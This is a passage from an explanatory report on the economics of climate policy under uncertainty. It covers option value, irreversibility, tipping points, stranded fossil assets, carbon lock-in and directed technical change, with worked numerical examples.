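So far in this report, more uncertainty has never strengthened the case for early action when average damage stayed the same. It can in the model that Saphores and Carr present in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*. A small amount of uncertainty can favor cutting emissions either earlier or later, but enough uncertainty means that the government should cut them immediately, unless the cuts were already cheap enough to justify that without any uncertainty.

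They too assume the cost is sunk. But they treat the stock of pollution as uncertain instead of the damage per ton, and assume damage rises faster than the stock. Fluctuations in the stock then raise average damage. If damage is the square of the stock, a stock of 10 does 100 units of damage, while an even chance of 5 or 15 does 125 on average.

Pindyck had also modelled an uncertain stock with damage that rose with the square of the stock, and still found that uncertainty favours delay. With a sunk cost of $4 billion, the threshold stock at which the government should act rises from about 13 million tons to almost 26 million when the random yearly movement rises from 1 million tons to 4 million. Part of that rise occurs because the model lets the stock fall below zero, which is physically impossible. Saphores (2002), in *Environmental Uncertainty and the Timing of Environmental Policy*,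 adds a floor at zero and gets a threshold of 18.5 million tons instead of 26 million. In his version, uncertainty still delays action, but the threshold never exceeds about 21 million tons, however large the uncertainty.

The result reverses because the two models make different assumptions about how the fluctuations depend on the stock. In Pindyck's model, the fluctuations are the same size however large the stock is. They add to average damage, but apart from the effect of the floor they add the same amount with or without the policy, so cutting emissions does not reduce that part of the harm. Saphores and Carr assume that a larger stock fluctuates more. Cutting emissions then reduces the fluctuations as well as the average stock, and this extra benefit grows with uncertainty while the cost of the policy stays fixed.

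Saphores's formula for one such case shows how strong the effect can be. With a clean atmosphere at the start and the same $4 billion policy, ending emissions prevents about $1.9 billion in damage if the stock does not fluctuate, and about $3.8 billion if it fluctuates by 20% a year. As the fluctuations approach 28% a year, expected damage grows without limit.

Saphores and Carr's assumption that fluctuations grow with the stock may describe the weather better than the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. In his 2001 paper, Pindyck says he has seen little empirical support for such fluctuations, because surprises in the stock come mostly from wrong forecasts of emissions. This is persuasive for carbon dioxide, since the amount in the air does not jump by 20% from one year to the next. But Saphores and Carr suggest that more greenhouse gas could make temperature and rainfall more variable,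 as well as raising the average temperature. If so, their result is relevant to climate policy mainly when the "stock" stands for climate disruption as a whole. They also say that the model is too simple for global warming, since it leaves out technological change and uncertainty about the value of the damage.

In a newer model, two kinds of uncertainty about damage itself have opposite effects on when a government acts. Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, assume that the cost of each unit of pollution moves at random around a trend, and that the government does not know whether the trend is up or down. It learns by watching the cost, and acts once it is confident enough that the trend is upward. The confidence it should require increases with time. On average, larger random movements make it wait longer, as in Pindyck's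 model, while a steeper trend in either direction makes it act earlier.

Basei and colleagues link the earlier action to the greater variance of the trend and of the government's beliefs about it. Part of the reason is probably that average damage now rises over time. If there is an even chance that damage will grow by 2% every year or shrink by 2% every year, average damage after fifty years is about 54% above today's level, because compound growth adds more than compound decline removes.

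## What climate models found when both irreversibilities were included

Pindyck's worked example uses a pollutant that decays at a constant rate, which understates how long carbon dioxide persists. At a removal rate of 0.5% a year, less than 1% of a tonne emitted today would still be in the air after a thousand years. In its fifth assessment, the IPCC projected that 15 to 40% of the carbon dioxide emitted up to 2100 would remain for longer than a thousand years. *Option Values and the Timing of Climate Policy* (Bretteville and Aaheim, 2003) explains that different processes take up the gas at different speeds, so no single lifetime describes it. Plants and surface water absorb a large part within decades, while the last part is removed only by slow reactions with sediment and rock.

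### How long the warming lasts

Temperature recovers even more slowly than the amount of gas in the air. Once emissions stop, the concentration begins to fall, which by itself would cool the planet. But the deep ocean, which had been slowing surface warming by absorbing heat, gradually warms and absorbs less. The two effects roughly cancel, so climate scientists expect the temperature to stay near its peak for decades and probably for centuries.

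Warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide ever emitted. The best estimate in the IPCC's sixth assessment is 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes. Lowering the temperature by 0.1°C would mean removing about 220 billion tonnes from the air. That is around five years of emissions at the 2025 rate, which the Global Carbon Project, a research network that tracks emissions, put at about 42 billion tonnes a year. At an illustrative price of $100 a tonne, the removal would cost $22 trillion. Warming is reversible in principle, but this cost puts it close to the irreversible end of the scale.

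Many scenarios that meet a temperature target rely on overshoot, in which the temperature passes the target and carbon removal later brings it back down. According to the IPCC's sixth assessment, sustained removal would gradually reverse the warming that carbon dioxide caused, but sea level rise would take centuries to millennia to reverse. Removal does not bring back extinct species. *Overconfidence in Climate Overshoot* (Schleussner et al., 2024) adds that the climate may respond more strongly than expected, and that the world might need several hundred billion tonnes of removal capacity just to hedge against this.

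### When permanence changes the decision

In a model where damage rises smoothly with the stock of a greenhouse gas, the fact that nobody can remove the gas from the air is not enough by itself to justify early cuts. Suppose a government emits freely for a decade and then learns that the damage is severe. If it can still reach the stock it now wants by emitting less in the next decade, its earlier choice was expensive but did not close off any option. It has lost an option only if reaching that stock would require negative emissions, which it cannot achieve.

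Bretteville and Aaheim model irreversible warming as a limit on abatement, which cannot exceed emissions in the same period. They show that this irreversibility gives early cuts an option value if and only if there is some chance of hitting the limit later. That chance is greater when a government cuts less today.

An invented example shows how much the limit matters. A government inherits a stock of gas that never decays and would add 40 units without controls. Damage is half the severity times the square of the final stock. Cutting emissions costs half the square of the cut. The severity is 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The table gives the average cost of inheriting one more unit, which the previous government should count as the future harm from its own emissions.

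| Inherited stock | Are negative emissions possible? | Cost if severity stays unknown | Cost if severity is known in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Makes no difference | 30 | 28 |
| 50 | No | 50 | 52.5 |
| 50 | Yes, at the same cost as cuts | 45 | 42 |

With a small inherited stock, a government that knows the severity emits 20 units if severity is low and 4 if it is high. Because that government can cut hardest when cuts matter most, an extra unit emitted earlier does less harm on average. So the earlier government should cut less if it expects better information, even though the gas is permanent and the model contains no sunk capital.

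With a stock of 50, the later government would want to emit −14 units after bad news. It can't go below zero, so an extra unit does more harm on average, and the prospect of information becomes a reason to cut emissions earlier. If the government can remove gas as cheaply as it can avoid emitting it, the limit disappears and the first pattern returns.

Removal is unlikely to be that cheap. *Optimal Climate Policy with Negative Emissions* criticises DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's integrated assessment model, for implying that abatement and removal have the same marginal cost (the cost of one more tonne). A model that treats these costs as equal makes warming look easier to reverse than it is.

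### The first estimates

In the 1990s several economists put uncertainty and learning into models of the world economy. Charles Kolstad used a version of DICE in which the damage from warming was uncertain. Leaving catastrophes aside, he concluded in 1994 that sunk investment affected the best policy more than the irreversibility of climate change did. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), also by Kolstad, suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility.

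In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails Epstein's test, so the test cannot be used to determine whether the prospect of better information calls for more or less abatement now. Many economists had assumed that it called for more, because they thought the result of Arrow, Fisher and Henry carried over to greenhouse gases. The Ulphs derived a sufficient condition of their own, then adapted an existing numerical model and found that, for most parameter values, present abatement should be lower if better information about damage is expected.

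According to *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1998), sunk investment cannot explain the Ulphs' result, because their model has no abatement capital. A more likely explanation is the one in the first row of the table: a government that will know more later can aim its later cuts better. Economists nevertheless often cite the result alongside Kolstad's as evidence that sunk investment outweighs lasting damage.

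The result is also narrower than it sounded in the press. Times Higher Education reported that the brothers had found that cutting carbon dioxide would be economically damaging and that increasing emissions might even be beneficial. The paper's summary compares a world that expects to learn with one that does not. Abatement can be lower in the world that expects to learn and still be well above zero.

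Other models gave different results. In a survey of this work, Ha-Duong reports that Stephen Peck and Thomas Teisberg (1993) found almost the same optimal emissions for the next 20 to 40 years regardless of how the uncertainty was resolved. Nordhaus (1994) found that adding uncertainty to DICE raised the optimal rate of emission control by about 50%. Ha-Duong takes this as evidence that environmental irreversibility matters, but the evidence is weak because uncertainty can raise average damage, and therefore the optimal level of control, even if all effects are reversible and nobody learns anything new.

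### Cut early or cut late?

Meanwhile, a more practical argument had started over when to cut emissions. The IPCC had drawn up emission paths that led to various ceilings for atmospheric carbon dioxide, with cuts starting soon. In 1996, *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, by Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds, presented paths that led to the same ceilings but stayed close to business as usual for the first years and fell faster afterwards.

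Wigley and colleagues had several reasons to expect that paths with later emissions cuts would be cheaper. Owners could keep power plants and factories until they wore out. Better technology would make later cuts less expensive, and discounting would shrink their cost further. Oceans and plants would also have more time to absorb the gas emitted early, so the world could emit more in total under the same ceiling. The researchers did not recommend doing nothing, because cheap cuts later depend on research and sensible investment now.

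Their comparison assumed that the ceiling was known. Ha-Duong, Michael Grubb and Jean-Charles Hourcade responded in 1997 with *Influence of Socioeconomic Inertia and Uncertainty on Optimal CO2-Emission Abatement*. A country that stays on a high emissions path and then learns that the ceiling must be low has to cut emissions quickly. In their model, the cost of abatement depends on both how much a country cuts and how fast the cuts grow. Rapid change is expensive because it means scrapping equipment early, and they argued that earlier models had understated this inertia. The more inertia there is, the better it is to start sooner and spread the effort over a longer period.

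Both sides were worried about wasted capital. The IPCC's second assessment, which Ha-Duong quotes, also warned that rapid cuts now risk retiring today's equipment early for no reason, while delay risks having to retire future equipment early. Investment irreversibility therefore favours waiting only if the later transition can be slow.

Ha-Duong's 1998 paper quantified its two-step choice, first between early and late cuts and then, in 2020, between ceilings of 450 and 550 parts per million. In the central case, the discount rate is 4%, a doubling of carbon dioxide costs 1.75% of world output, and there is a 10% chance that damage is 7.8 times its low value. The energy system has a characteristic adjustment time of 50 years. The table shows the cost of the early path minus the cost of the late one, as a percentage of 1990 world output, so a negative figure means that early cuts are cheaper.

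| Case | Ignoring later learning | Planning to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Discount rate of 5% | 2.12 | 1.66 |
| Discount rate of 3% | −13.3 | −3.99 |
| Doubling costs 2.5% of output | −2.41 | −0.79 |
| Adjustment time of 20 years | −0.56 | −0.26 |
| Adjustment time of 200 years | 1.24 | 0.61 |
| 50% chance of high damage | −10.9 | −6.05 |
| 2% chance of high damage | 1.57 | 1.52 |

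In the central case, the quasi-option value of early cuts is the difference between the two columns, 0.25% of world output or about $50 billion. This is half the apparent cost of early cuts when the analyst ignores learning. The quasi-option value was positive in six of the ten cases Ha-Duong ran, so he concluded that environmental irreversibility usually dominates.

The figures support the more limited conclusion that learning narrows the cost gap between the two paths but never changes which is cheaper. The gap narrows in every case because a government that can adjust later loses less from a poor start. The option value is positive only in the six cases where the late path was already cheaper. In the other four, early cuts were already the better choice, and learning reduced their advantage. Lowering the discount rate from 4% to 3% does change which path is cheaper. Ha-Duong attributes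 the lack of such a change from learning to his design, which offers only two paths. A government free to choose any path in between would probably respond to a halved penalty for early cuts by cutting somewhat more at the start.

The figure of one half also varies with the assumptions, from 3% of the apparent cost, when high damage is very unlikely, to 70%, when the discount rate is low.

The date in the model has passed, and economists still disagree about how much damage warming does. Meanwhile, the choice of ceiling has become harder. The Global Carbon Project put the average carbon dioxide concentration for 2025 at about 426 parts per million (ppm). At recent growth of about 2.5 ppm a year, it will pass 450 ppm in about ten years.

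### Tipping points

In all these models except those with a catastrophe, damage rises gradually, and a government that has emitted too much can make up for at least part of the excess. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet or an ocean current, shifts to a new state and does not return even when the temperature falls back. Neither abatement nor carbon removal can then restore what was lost. In the two-period example, a one-off loss could change the advice from waiting to acting. Tipping points likewise raise the value of early cuts, but it is harder to determine by how much.

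*Watch Your Step* (Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger, 2014) modelled a policymaker who does not know which temperature would trigger a tipping point. Each time the temperature reaches a new high and nothing tips, the policymaker learns that the threshold must be higher than that. This is dependent learning, because the only way to find out that a temperature is safe is to reach it. The possibility of tipping lowered the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. Their *Economics of Tipping the Climate Dominoes* (2016) included three tipping points that can make one another more likely. This nearly doubled today's optimal carbon tax, lowered peak warming by about 1°C, and raised the cost of delaying the best policy until mid-century by nearly 150%.

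Yongyang Cai and Thomas Lontzek modelled tipping as a random event that becomes more likely as temperature rises. In their 2015 paper with Kenneth Judd and Timothy Lenton, a single tipping point raised the optimal carbon tax by about 50% under cautious assumptions, and by more than 200% if the tipping was fast and its impact large. In a 2016 paper by Cai, Lenton and Lontzek with five interacting tipping points, the social cost of carbon rose from $15 to $116 a tonne, partly because the higher figure also assumes a society that dislikes risk more than the one in the standard model.

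These prices depend on inputs that nobody has measured. Cai and colleagues took the probabilities from a survey of climate scientists' judgements. The size of the economic loss after tipping is largely the modellers' assumption, and the gap between 50% and 200% shows how much it affects the price.

Simon Dietz and colleagues tried to depend less on such judgements in *Economic Impacts of Tipping Points in the Climate System* (2021). They combined published models of the physical processes behind eight tipping points, such as thawing permafrost and melting ice sheets. In their main estimate, tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by about 25%, far less than an eightfold rise, with roughly a 10% chance of more than doubling it. A group that included Lenton replied in 2022 that damage estimates this low could not be reconciled with the scientific literature. Part of the dispute is about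 what living with, say, a much weaker Atlantic current would cost people, which can't be worked out from climate physics.

### Why the models disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from modeling details that don't appear in the headline results. Bretteville and Aaheim report two in Kolstad's work. With his parameters, the government never wants negative emissions, so the limit that would make warming irreversible never takes effect. His model also assumes that abatement capital lasts forever, and Kjell Arne Brekke and a co-author found that even a small rate of depreciation reversed Kolstad's conclusion.

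Narain and Fisher also object to Kolstad's definition of sunk capital as capital that wears out slowly. In their view, a government that built too many scrubbers regrets that it cannot convert them to another use, which can be true however long the equipment lasts. They therefore call capital sunk if it is too expensive to convert. They also require that an irreversible gas hardly decay, whereas Kolstad and the Ulphs required only that emissions could not be negative.

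With these definitions and with learning included, the persistence of the gas had a stronger effect in the simulations than the difficulty of converting capital. Making capital harder to convert raised consumption by less than 1%, which means slightly less investment in abatement. Making the gas more persistent lowered consumption by much more. When the probability of a catastrophe also depended on the amount of gas in the air, the effect of sunk capital disappeared. The numbers were only illustrative, and even the more persistent gas lost 30% of its stock each period, compared with 50% for the less persistent one.

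Four years later the same two economists ranked the two effects the other way round. Fisher and Narain (2002), in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk and Irreversibility*, again found that sunk capital lowers early investment in abatement and that the persistence of greenhouse gases raises it, but this time they found the effect of sunk capital "much stronger". They changed this to "stronger" in the version published in 2003.

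The two papers cover different lengths of time. The 1998 paper followed the economy over many periods as it approached a steady state, where small annual additions to the stock have had time to build up. The later one has only two periods and examines how much to invest in the first. Bretteville and Aaheim attribute its result to how little concentrations change in ten years. At today's growth rate, a decade adds about 25 parts per million to 426, or 6%, while the whole cost of a large investment programme can be sunk in that time. Fisher and Narain had themselves argued in *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital* (2000) that for greenhouse gases the pressing choice is how soon and how strictly to act, and that the distant steady state matters less. By that standard, the later ranking is more relevant to a single decade's decision. It is less informative about a government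 that chooses to wait decade after decade.

In Asbjørn Torvanger's three-period model from 1997, the risk of irreversible change also depends on emissions, and the climate effect dominates. In a 2003 model by Aaheim, the two effects tend to cancel out when a government updates its policy frequently, because each step then commits it to less in either direction.

Modellers made simplifications of this kind partly because each additional uncertain quantity in a model makes it much harder to solve. Many of the early studies therefore had two or three decision dates, or resolved all the uncertainty at once. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) lists models that combine climate and economy among those that overwhelm traditional methods.

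According to Bretteville and Aaheim, Anthony Fisher gave a plainer explanation in 2001. The models that favoured waiting used parameter values under which delay costs little, so climate irreversibility had little influence on the result. Tipping-point models replace those values with a loss that delay can make permanent, and their optimal carbon prices are much higher. A later dispute between Nordhaus and Martin Weitzman centred on how large a loss to assume and how much weight to give it when its probability is very small.

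## Stranded assets and carbon lock-in

A country that postpones climate policy for ten years still has to replace old power stations and meet growing demand for electricity. Companies will build new plants in that time, and some will probably burn coal or gas. The early models of learning and irreversibility counted the sunk cost of equipment that cuts emissions, but they mostly left out the money spent on polluting equipment during the delay.

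Discussions of wasted capital often conflate three problems. Sunk abatement capital is money spent on needless emissions cuts, such as a scrubber on a plant whose exhaust turns out to be harmless. Stranded fossil capital is polluting equipment that is retired early, such as a coal plant that shuts after fifteen years. Carbon lock-in is the tendency of existing plants, networks and interests to keep emissions high. For example, a coal plant usually comes with a mine, a railway line and workers who can vote against closing it.

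Sunk costs are a reason to delay climate policy only when the investment can wait, as with a scrubber that a firm can still buy later. But a firm that needs a new power station this year has to sink money into some kind of plant now. If it chooses coal because the policy is undecided, stranding and lock-in are consequences of the delay.

### A plant that lasts 40 years

Suppose, with invented figures, that an electricity company must replace an old power station now. A coal plant costs €2 billion to build and €200 million a year to run, and it emits 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A clean plant that supplies the same electricity costs €7 billion to build and almost nothing to run. Both last 40 years. If construction costs are spread evenly over those years, with interest at a 4% discount rate, the coal plant costs €301 million a year in total and the clean plant €354 million.

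The table compares three plans over 40 years. If the company switches in year 15, the table includes only the new clean plant's first 25 years.

| Plan | Cost today (€ billion) | Emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Coal for 40 years | 5.96 | 200 |
| Coal for 15 years, then clean | 7.29 | 75 |
| Clean from the start | 7.00 | 0 |

The company's cheapest option is to run the coal plant for its full life if nobody charges for emissions, but it would have done better to build the clean plant at the start if the government closes the coal plant in year 15. Coal saves the company €585 million over the first 15 years, but the 25 years of service it then gives up are worth €877 million in today's money.

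On cost alone, the company should build the clean plant only if it thinks early closure is more than 78% likely. If early closure is 50% likely, starting with coal is about €0.37 billion cheaper on average, because the plant can keep running if the news about the climate is good. Waiting for information therefore still has some value, but harm of only about €7 a tonne during the first 15 years would cancel that advantage.

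The example also shows how lock-in works. Before construction, a steady carbon price of about €11 a tonne would make the clean plant the cheaper choice. Once the coal plant is built, its €2 billion construction cost is sunk, so the company compares the €200 million annual cost of running it with the full annual cost of a clean replacement, €354 million. It then takes a carbon price of about €31 a tonne to make the company switch. The company's reasoning also holds for society, since closing the plant would not recover the steel and labour used to build it.

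A company that wants to wait for better information should avoid a new 40-year commitment of either kind. It might repair the old station and run it for a few more years, if it can do so at a reasonable price. The repaired station would still emit, but the company would have much less to lose when the better information arrived.

### When to stop building

If a country expects strict climate policy later, it should stop building coal plants well before it stops using them. Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva (2018), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, derive this from the position of an investor who can't turn a power plant back into cash. While investors are still building, the return on a plant after wear and tear has to match what they could earn elsewhere. If the return will later fall below that level, higher returns beforehand have to make up for it:

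Σ w(r − δ − e) over the earlier years ≥ Σ w(e − r + δ) over the later years

Here r is the plant's yearly return, δ is the share of it that wears out each year, e is the return on other investments, and w is the weight that discounting and wear give to each year. Returns rise above normal only if plants become scarce, so investors have to stop building while coal power is still profitable. Baldwin and colleagues compare this to coach companies, which stopped investing in equipment and horses when railways arrived in the first half of the nineteenth century. Fares rose, which sped up the move to rail.

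They then add fossil-fuel and renewable power plants to a version of DICE. Whether owners can convert their dirty plants to other uses makes almost no difference this century under DICE's own estimate of climate damage, but it makes a large difference if damage rises steeply above 2°C of warming. In that second case, investment in dirty plants should end in 2020 if owners cannot convert them and in 2027 if they can. The model starts in 2012, so the seven-year gap is more useful than the dates.

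Even on the best path, some coal plants stand idle from about 2045. A plant may have earned back its cost before then, so the fact that it is stranded doesn't prove that somebody made a mistake.

Sunk dirty capital is a reason to cut emissions sooner in this model, whereas sunk abatement capital was a reason to cut them later in Kolstad's work. Clean plants are irreversible in this model too, but because it contains no uncertainty, building one never turns out to be a mistake. The model therefore accounts for the cost of overbuilding coal but not the risk of overbuilding clean plants.

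The result also conflicts with the green paradox. In 2008, the economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that announcing a strict future policy could increase emissions today, because owners of coal mines and oil fields who expect a carbon tax to rise will extract and sell more fuel before the tax makes it worth less. Baldwin and colleagues point out that investors in power plants have the opposite incentive and respond to the same announcement by building fewer plants, which reduces the demand for fuel.

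Both effects can occur at once, and the full model includes a fuel producer as well as power companies. The paradox is probably weaker for coal than for oil. Coal is so plentiful that its owners give up little by leaving some for later, and it has little use without plants to burn it.

All of this requires investors to believe the announcement, and the model assumes they foresee the policy perfectly. In practice, investors who doubt the announcement will keep building plants, and the government will later have to strand those plants or give up its target.

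If the government can use only one instrument, meeting the strict target costs less with a carbon tax than with a renewables subsidy. Compared with using both, the welfare loss is 2.49% of initial consumption for the tax and 3.56% for the subsidy. Under the milder damage estimate, the subsidy does slightly better. A subsidy makes clean plants cheaper but gives owners no direct reason to run their existing coal plants less, a drawback that matters more when the target is strict.

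### Starting with the slow sectors

Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade argued for an early start because rapid change is expensive. For the same reason, the cheapest cuts are not always the best ones to make first. Planners often use an abatement cost curve, which ranks measures from lowest to highest cost per tonne. Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2017), in *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense*, show that following this order can be a mistake when the curve ignores how long each measure takes.

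Suppose a country needs 30 metro lines within 30 years. Crews and tunnelling machines are scarce, so the yearly cost rises with the square of the number of lines under construction. Building one line a year costs 1 unit annually, while building three costs 9. At a discount rate of 4%, building one line a year from the start costs 17 units in present value. Waiting 20 years and then building three a year costs 33. Discounting narrows the gap, but the late programme still costs almost twice as much.

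The economists ran two models with the same carbon budget for 2007 to 2030 and similar cost data. In the model based on cost curves, first-year spending is $100 billion and emissions fall by 12 billion tonnes, about 40% of the world total, which no real economy could achieve. In the other, each cut requires long-lived equipment that costs more to build quickly. First-year spending in that model is $300 billion, and emissions fall by less than 1 billion tonnes. Yet the starting carbon prices are almost the same, at $17 and $18.60 a tonne.

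The amount worth spending to avoid one more tonne, ℓ, therefore differs from the carbon price, p:

ℓ = p + dc′/dt

The last term is the yearly change in c′, the cost of adding one more unit of clean equipment. In a sector with a long transition ahead, this cost rises at first as the pace of construction increases. Installing equipment now avoids building it later at a higher cost. In the simulation, it can be better to spend $25 a tonne in industry than $15 a tonne in buildings. This result doesn't depend on clean technology becoming cheaper with use, which would be a separate reason to start early.

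The numbers are only illustrative, since the cost data are old and the simulation stops in 2030. A bigger limitation is that the simulation treats the carbon budget as known from the start. Money spent on a metro line that turns out to be unnecessary is as impossible to recover as money spent on a scrubber. The argument is therefore most convincing for sectors that would have to change under almost any plausible climate target.

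Long-lived clean equipment also preserves some of a policy's emissions cuts after repeal. In *Climate Policy*, a column about the paper, the same economists note that in a cost-curve model, emissions return to their old path as soon as the policy ends. In their own model, emissions stay lower for years because the insulation and electric cars are still there.

### Emissions built into existing equipment

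Researchers measure part of carbon lock-in by estimating committed emissions, the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will emit if owners keep using it as they have in the past. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimated these emissions for the world's power plants, factories, vehicles and buildings as of 2018. It assumed a life of 40 years for power plants and industrial boilers and 15 years for cars, and arrived at a total of 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than half of it from electricity. Power plants proposed or under construction would add 188 billion tonnes. The IPCC's sixth assessment later gave very similar central figures, 660 billion tonnes for existing equipment and 850 billion with planned power plants included.

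China accounted for 41% of the existing commitment, largely because its equipment was new. Its coal plants were 11 years old on average, compared with almost 40 in the United States, so closing plants early would waste much more in China.

These totals are conditional estimates rather than forecasts. Tong and colleagues' estimates of committed emissions range from 226 billion to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on how long and how intensively owners use the equipment. A five-year change in the assumed life of power plants and industrial equipment changes the total by 70 to 100 billion tonnes. *Quantifying operational lifetimes for coal power plants under the Paris goals*, also from 2019, stresses that governments and companies can reduce committed emissions by cancelling projects and closing plants early. Completing all the coal plants then proposed would have added 3.6 billion tonnes of greenhouse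 gases in 2030 alone.

Researchers also disagreed about whether existing equipment had already put the 1.5°C target out of reach. Tong and colleagues compared their estimate of 658 billion tonnes with a remaining carbon budget of 420 to 580 billion. Earlier the same year, *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5°C warming* had found a 64% chance of staying below 1.5°C if, from the end of 2018, owners retired carbon-intensive equipment at the end of its design life. Tong and colleagues say such studies rely on an idealised phase-out and large cuts in other causes of warming.

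The remaining budget for 1.5°C is now much smaller, at 170 billion tonnes, or about four years of current emissions, according to Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025). The 2018 equipment has since emitted part of its committed total. But even if it had produced all the world's fossil emissions from 2019 to 2025, at the record 2025 rate of 38.1 billion tonnes a year, more than 390 billion tonnes of that total would remain. Staying within the budget therefore requires retiring a great deal of equipment early, or capturing and removing carbon on a very large scale.

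The power sector shows signs of change. Its emissions fell by 0.9% in 2025, while total emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose by 0.7% (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*).

The power sector is also one of the cheaper places to retire equipment early, measured by the value of the equipment scrapped. Tong and colleagues valued all the world's emitting energy equipment at about $22 trillion after depreciation. Power and industry made up less than a quarter of that value but more than three quarters of committed emissions, or roughly $10 of equipment per tonne of those emissions. That figure excludes the cost of replacing the electricity and industrial output.

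### Who loses when assets are stranded

The $22 trillion is the value of all the equipment, not an estimate of how much climate policy would strand. McGlade and Ekins (2015), cited by Baldwin and colleagues, looked at the fossil fuels themselves and estimated that a 2°C limit would leave a third of oil reserves, half of gas reserves and more than 80% of coal reserves in the ground. These shares of physical reserves are a poor guide to financial losses, because some of the fuel would have earned its owners almost nothing.

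*Macroeconomic impact of stranded fossil fuel assets* (2018), by Jean-François Mercure and colleagues, estimated a discounted loss of $1 trillion to $4 trillion in global wealth. Part of that loss would occur without any new climate policy, because clean technology was already reducing demand. *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (2022), by Gregor Semieniuk and colleagues, estimated that lost future profits from oil and gas production alone would exceed $1 trillion under plausible changes in what investors expect from climate policy. The two estimates overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice.

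Much of the money that owners lose on stranded assets goes to buyers. Suppose an oil field can still produce 10 million barrels at a cost of $40 each, and the owner expects to sell them for $70. The field is worth $300 million. If demand weakens and the price falls to $50, it is worth $100 million. The owner has lost $200 million, but buyers pay $200 million less for the same oil. If the price falls to $30, the owner shuts the field, and any wells and pipelines with no other use are wasted. Their construction cost is a real loss to society, but it may be much smaller than the profits the owner expected.

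Mercure and colleagues found the same pattern between countries. Importers such as China and the European Union would gain and producers such as Russia, the United States and Canada would lose, with the gains and losses largely offsetting each other in world output. Most of the effect in their results is therefore a transfer, although they give no percentage that applies to every stranded asset. More of the loss is real when a power plant closes early, because much of the plant's value comes from equipment that people had to build.

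Transfers still matter for lock-in, because the people who would lose have reason to resist the policy. Semieniuk and colleagues traced the ownership of more than 43,000 oil and gas production assets and found that most of the risk falls on private investors, overwhelmingly in rich countries. Many of these investors are exposed through pension funds. A government that wants to strand these assets may therefore face opposition from its future pensioners, even if the country as a whole would gain.

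### Investing under a policy that may not last

Pindyck expected firms to put off some investments if they thought the government might reverse its policy. Ceccarelli, Li and colleagues looked for this caution in business contracts from 2008 to 2024 in *Climate Investment Irreversibility* (2026). They treated joint ventures, research partnerships and equity stakes as hard to reverse, and supply and licensing contracts as easier to reverse. For example, an airline's contract to buy low-carbon fuel would count as easier to reverse than a partnership to develop it.

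Firms under a carbon price were 4.2 percentage points more likely to have a reversible clean-technology contract and 2.3 points more likely to have an irreversible one. Ceccarelli and colleagues conclude that carbon pricing alone mainly encourages flexible commitments. But irreversible contracts were rarer to begin with, at about 3% of yearly observations compared with 7% for reversible ones, so their proportional increase was at least as large.

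The comparison between countries is better evidence. The effect of carbon pricing on the chance of having an irreversible contract was almost three times as large in politically stable countries as in less stable ones. The difference was greater for expensive technologies, which a firm would most regret if the policy changed.

American firms were cautious in a similar way after the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidised clean technology. Reversible contracts increased more than irreversible ones for the technologies the Act supported, while the two increased by similar amounts for other clean technologies. The caution was reasonable, since Congress ended or shortened many of the Act's tax credits in July 2025.

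These are correlations, and the stability index measures the risk that a government will collapse, which is only loosely related to the risk that it will repeal a carbon price. The data cover the type of contract firms chose but not how long they postponed projects. Choosing a contract that is easy to leave fits the theory of waiting, but it is indirect evidence of delay.

In the coal plant example, the company had to be 78% sure of early closure before it would choose the clean plant on cost alone. A policy that might not survive the next election is unlikely to make it that confident.

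Compensation can weaken the incentive further. Suppose the company expects the government to refund the €877 million it would lose through early closure, much as Germany agreed to compensate LEAG. Starting with coal would then cost the company €6.41 billion even if closure were certain, which is less than the €7 billion for the clean plant. Paying the owners of existing plants may be a sensible way to close them early. But the government also has to convince companies that it won't compensate them for closing plants built from now on, or they will have little reason to stop building more.

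## Why early climate action can redirect innovation cheaply

A climate policy too short-lived to persuade companies to build clean plants can still have a lasting effect if it changes what engineers and scientists work on. After the policy ends, other researchers can build on what they learned about solar cells or batteries.

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) turned this idea into a model of economic growth in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. They found that a government can sometimes use temporary policies to move innovation permanently from polluting to clean technology. Delay makes this harder because the polluting technology keeps improving. Wigley and colleagues had counted cheaper technology as a reason to postpone emissions cuts, but in this model clean technology improves only when researchers work on it.

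### How researchers choose what to work on

The model's economy makes everything it consumes from a clean input and a dirty one, such as electricity from wind and from coal. Workers produce both with machines, but only the dirty input harms the environment. Each scientist chooses whether to work on clean or dirty machines. If she succeeds, she improves a machine by a fixed percentage and earns the profits from it for one period. She builds on the existing machine, so the same percentage improvement is worth more in a sector that is already advanced.

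Scientists go where they expect the higher profit. The ratio of expected profits from clean and dirty research is

Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

The letters c and d stand for clean and dirty, and η is the chance that a research project succeeds. The other three ratios are the effects that give the theory its name:

- The price effect, from the input prices p, favours the sector whose product is more expensive.
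- The market-size effect, from the number of workers L who use the machines, favours the larger sector.
- The existing-knowledge effect, from the average productivity A of the machines, favours the more advanced sector.

The exponent contains α, the weight of machines in production, which is one third in the paper's calibration.

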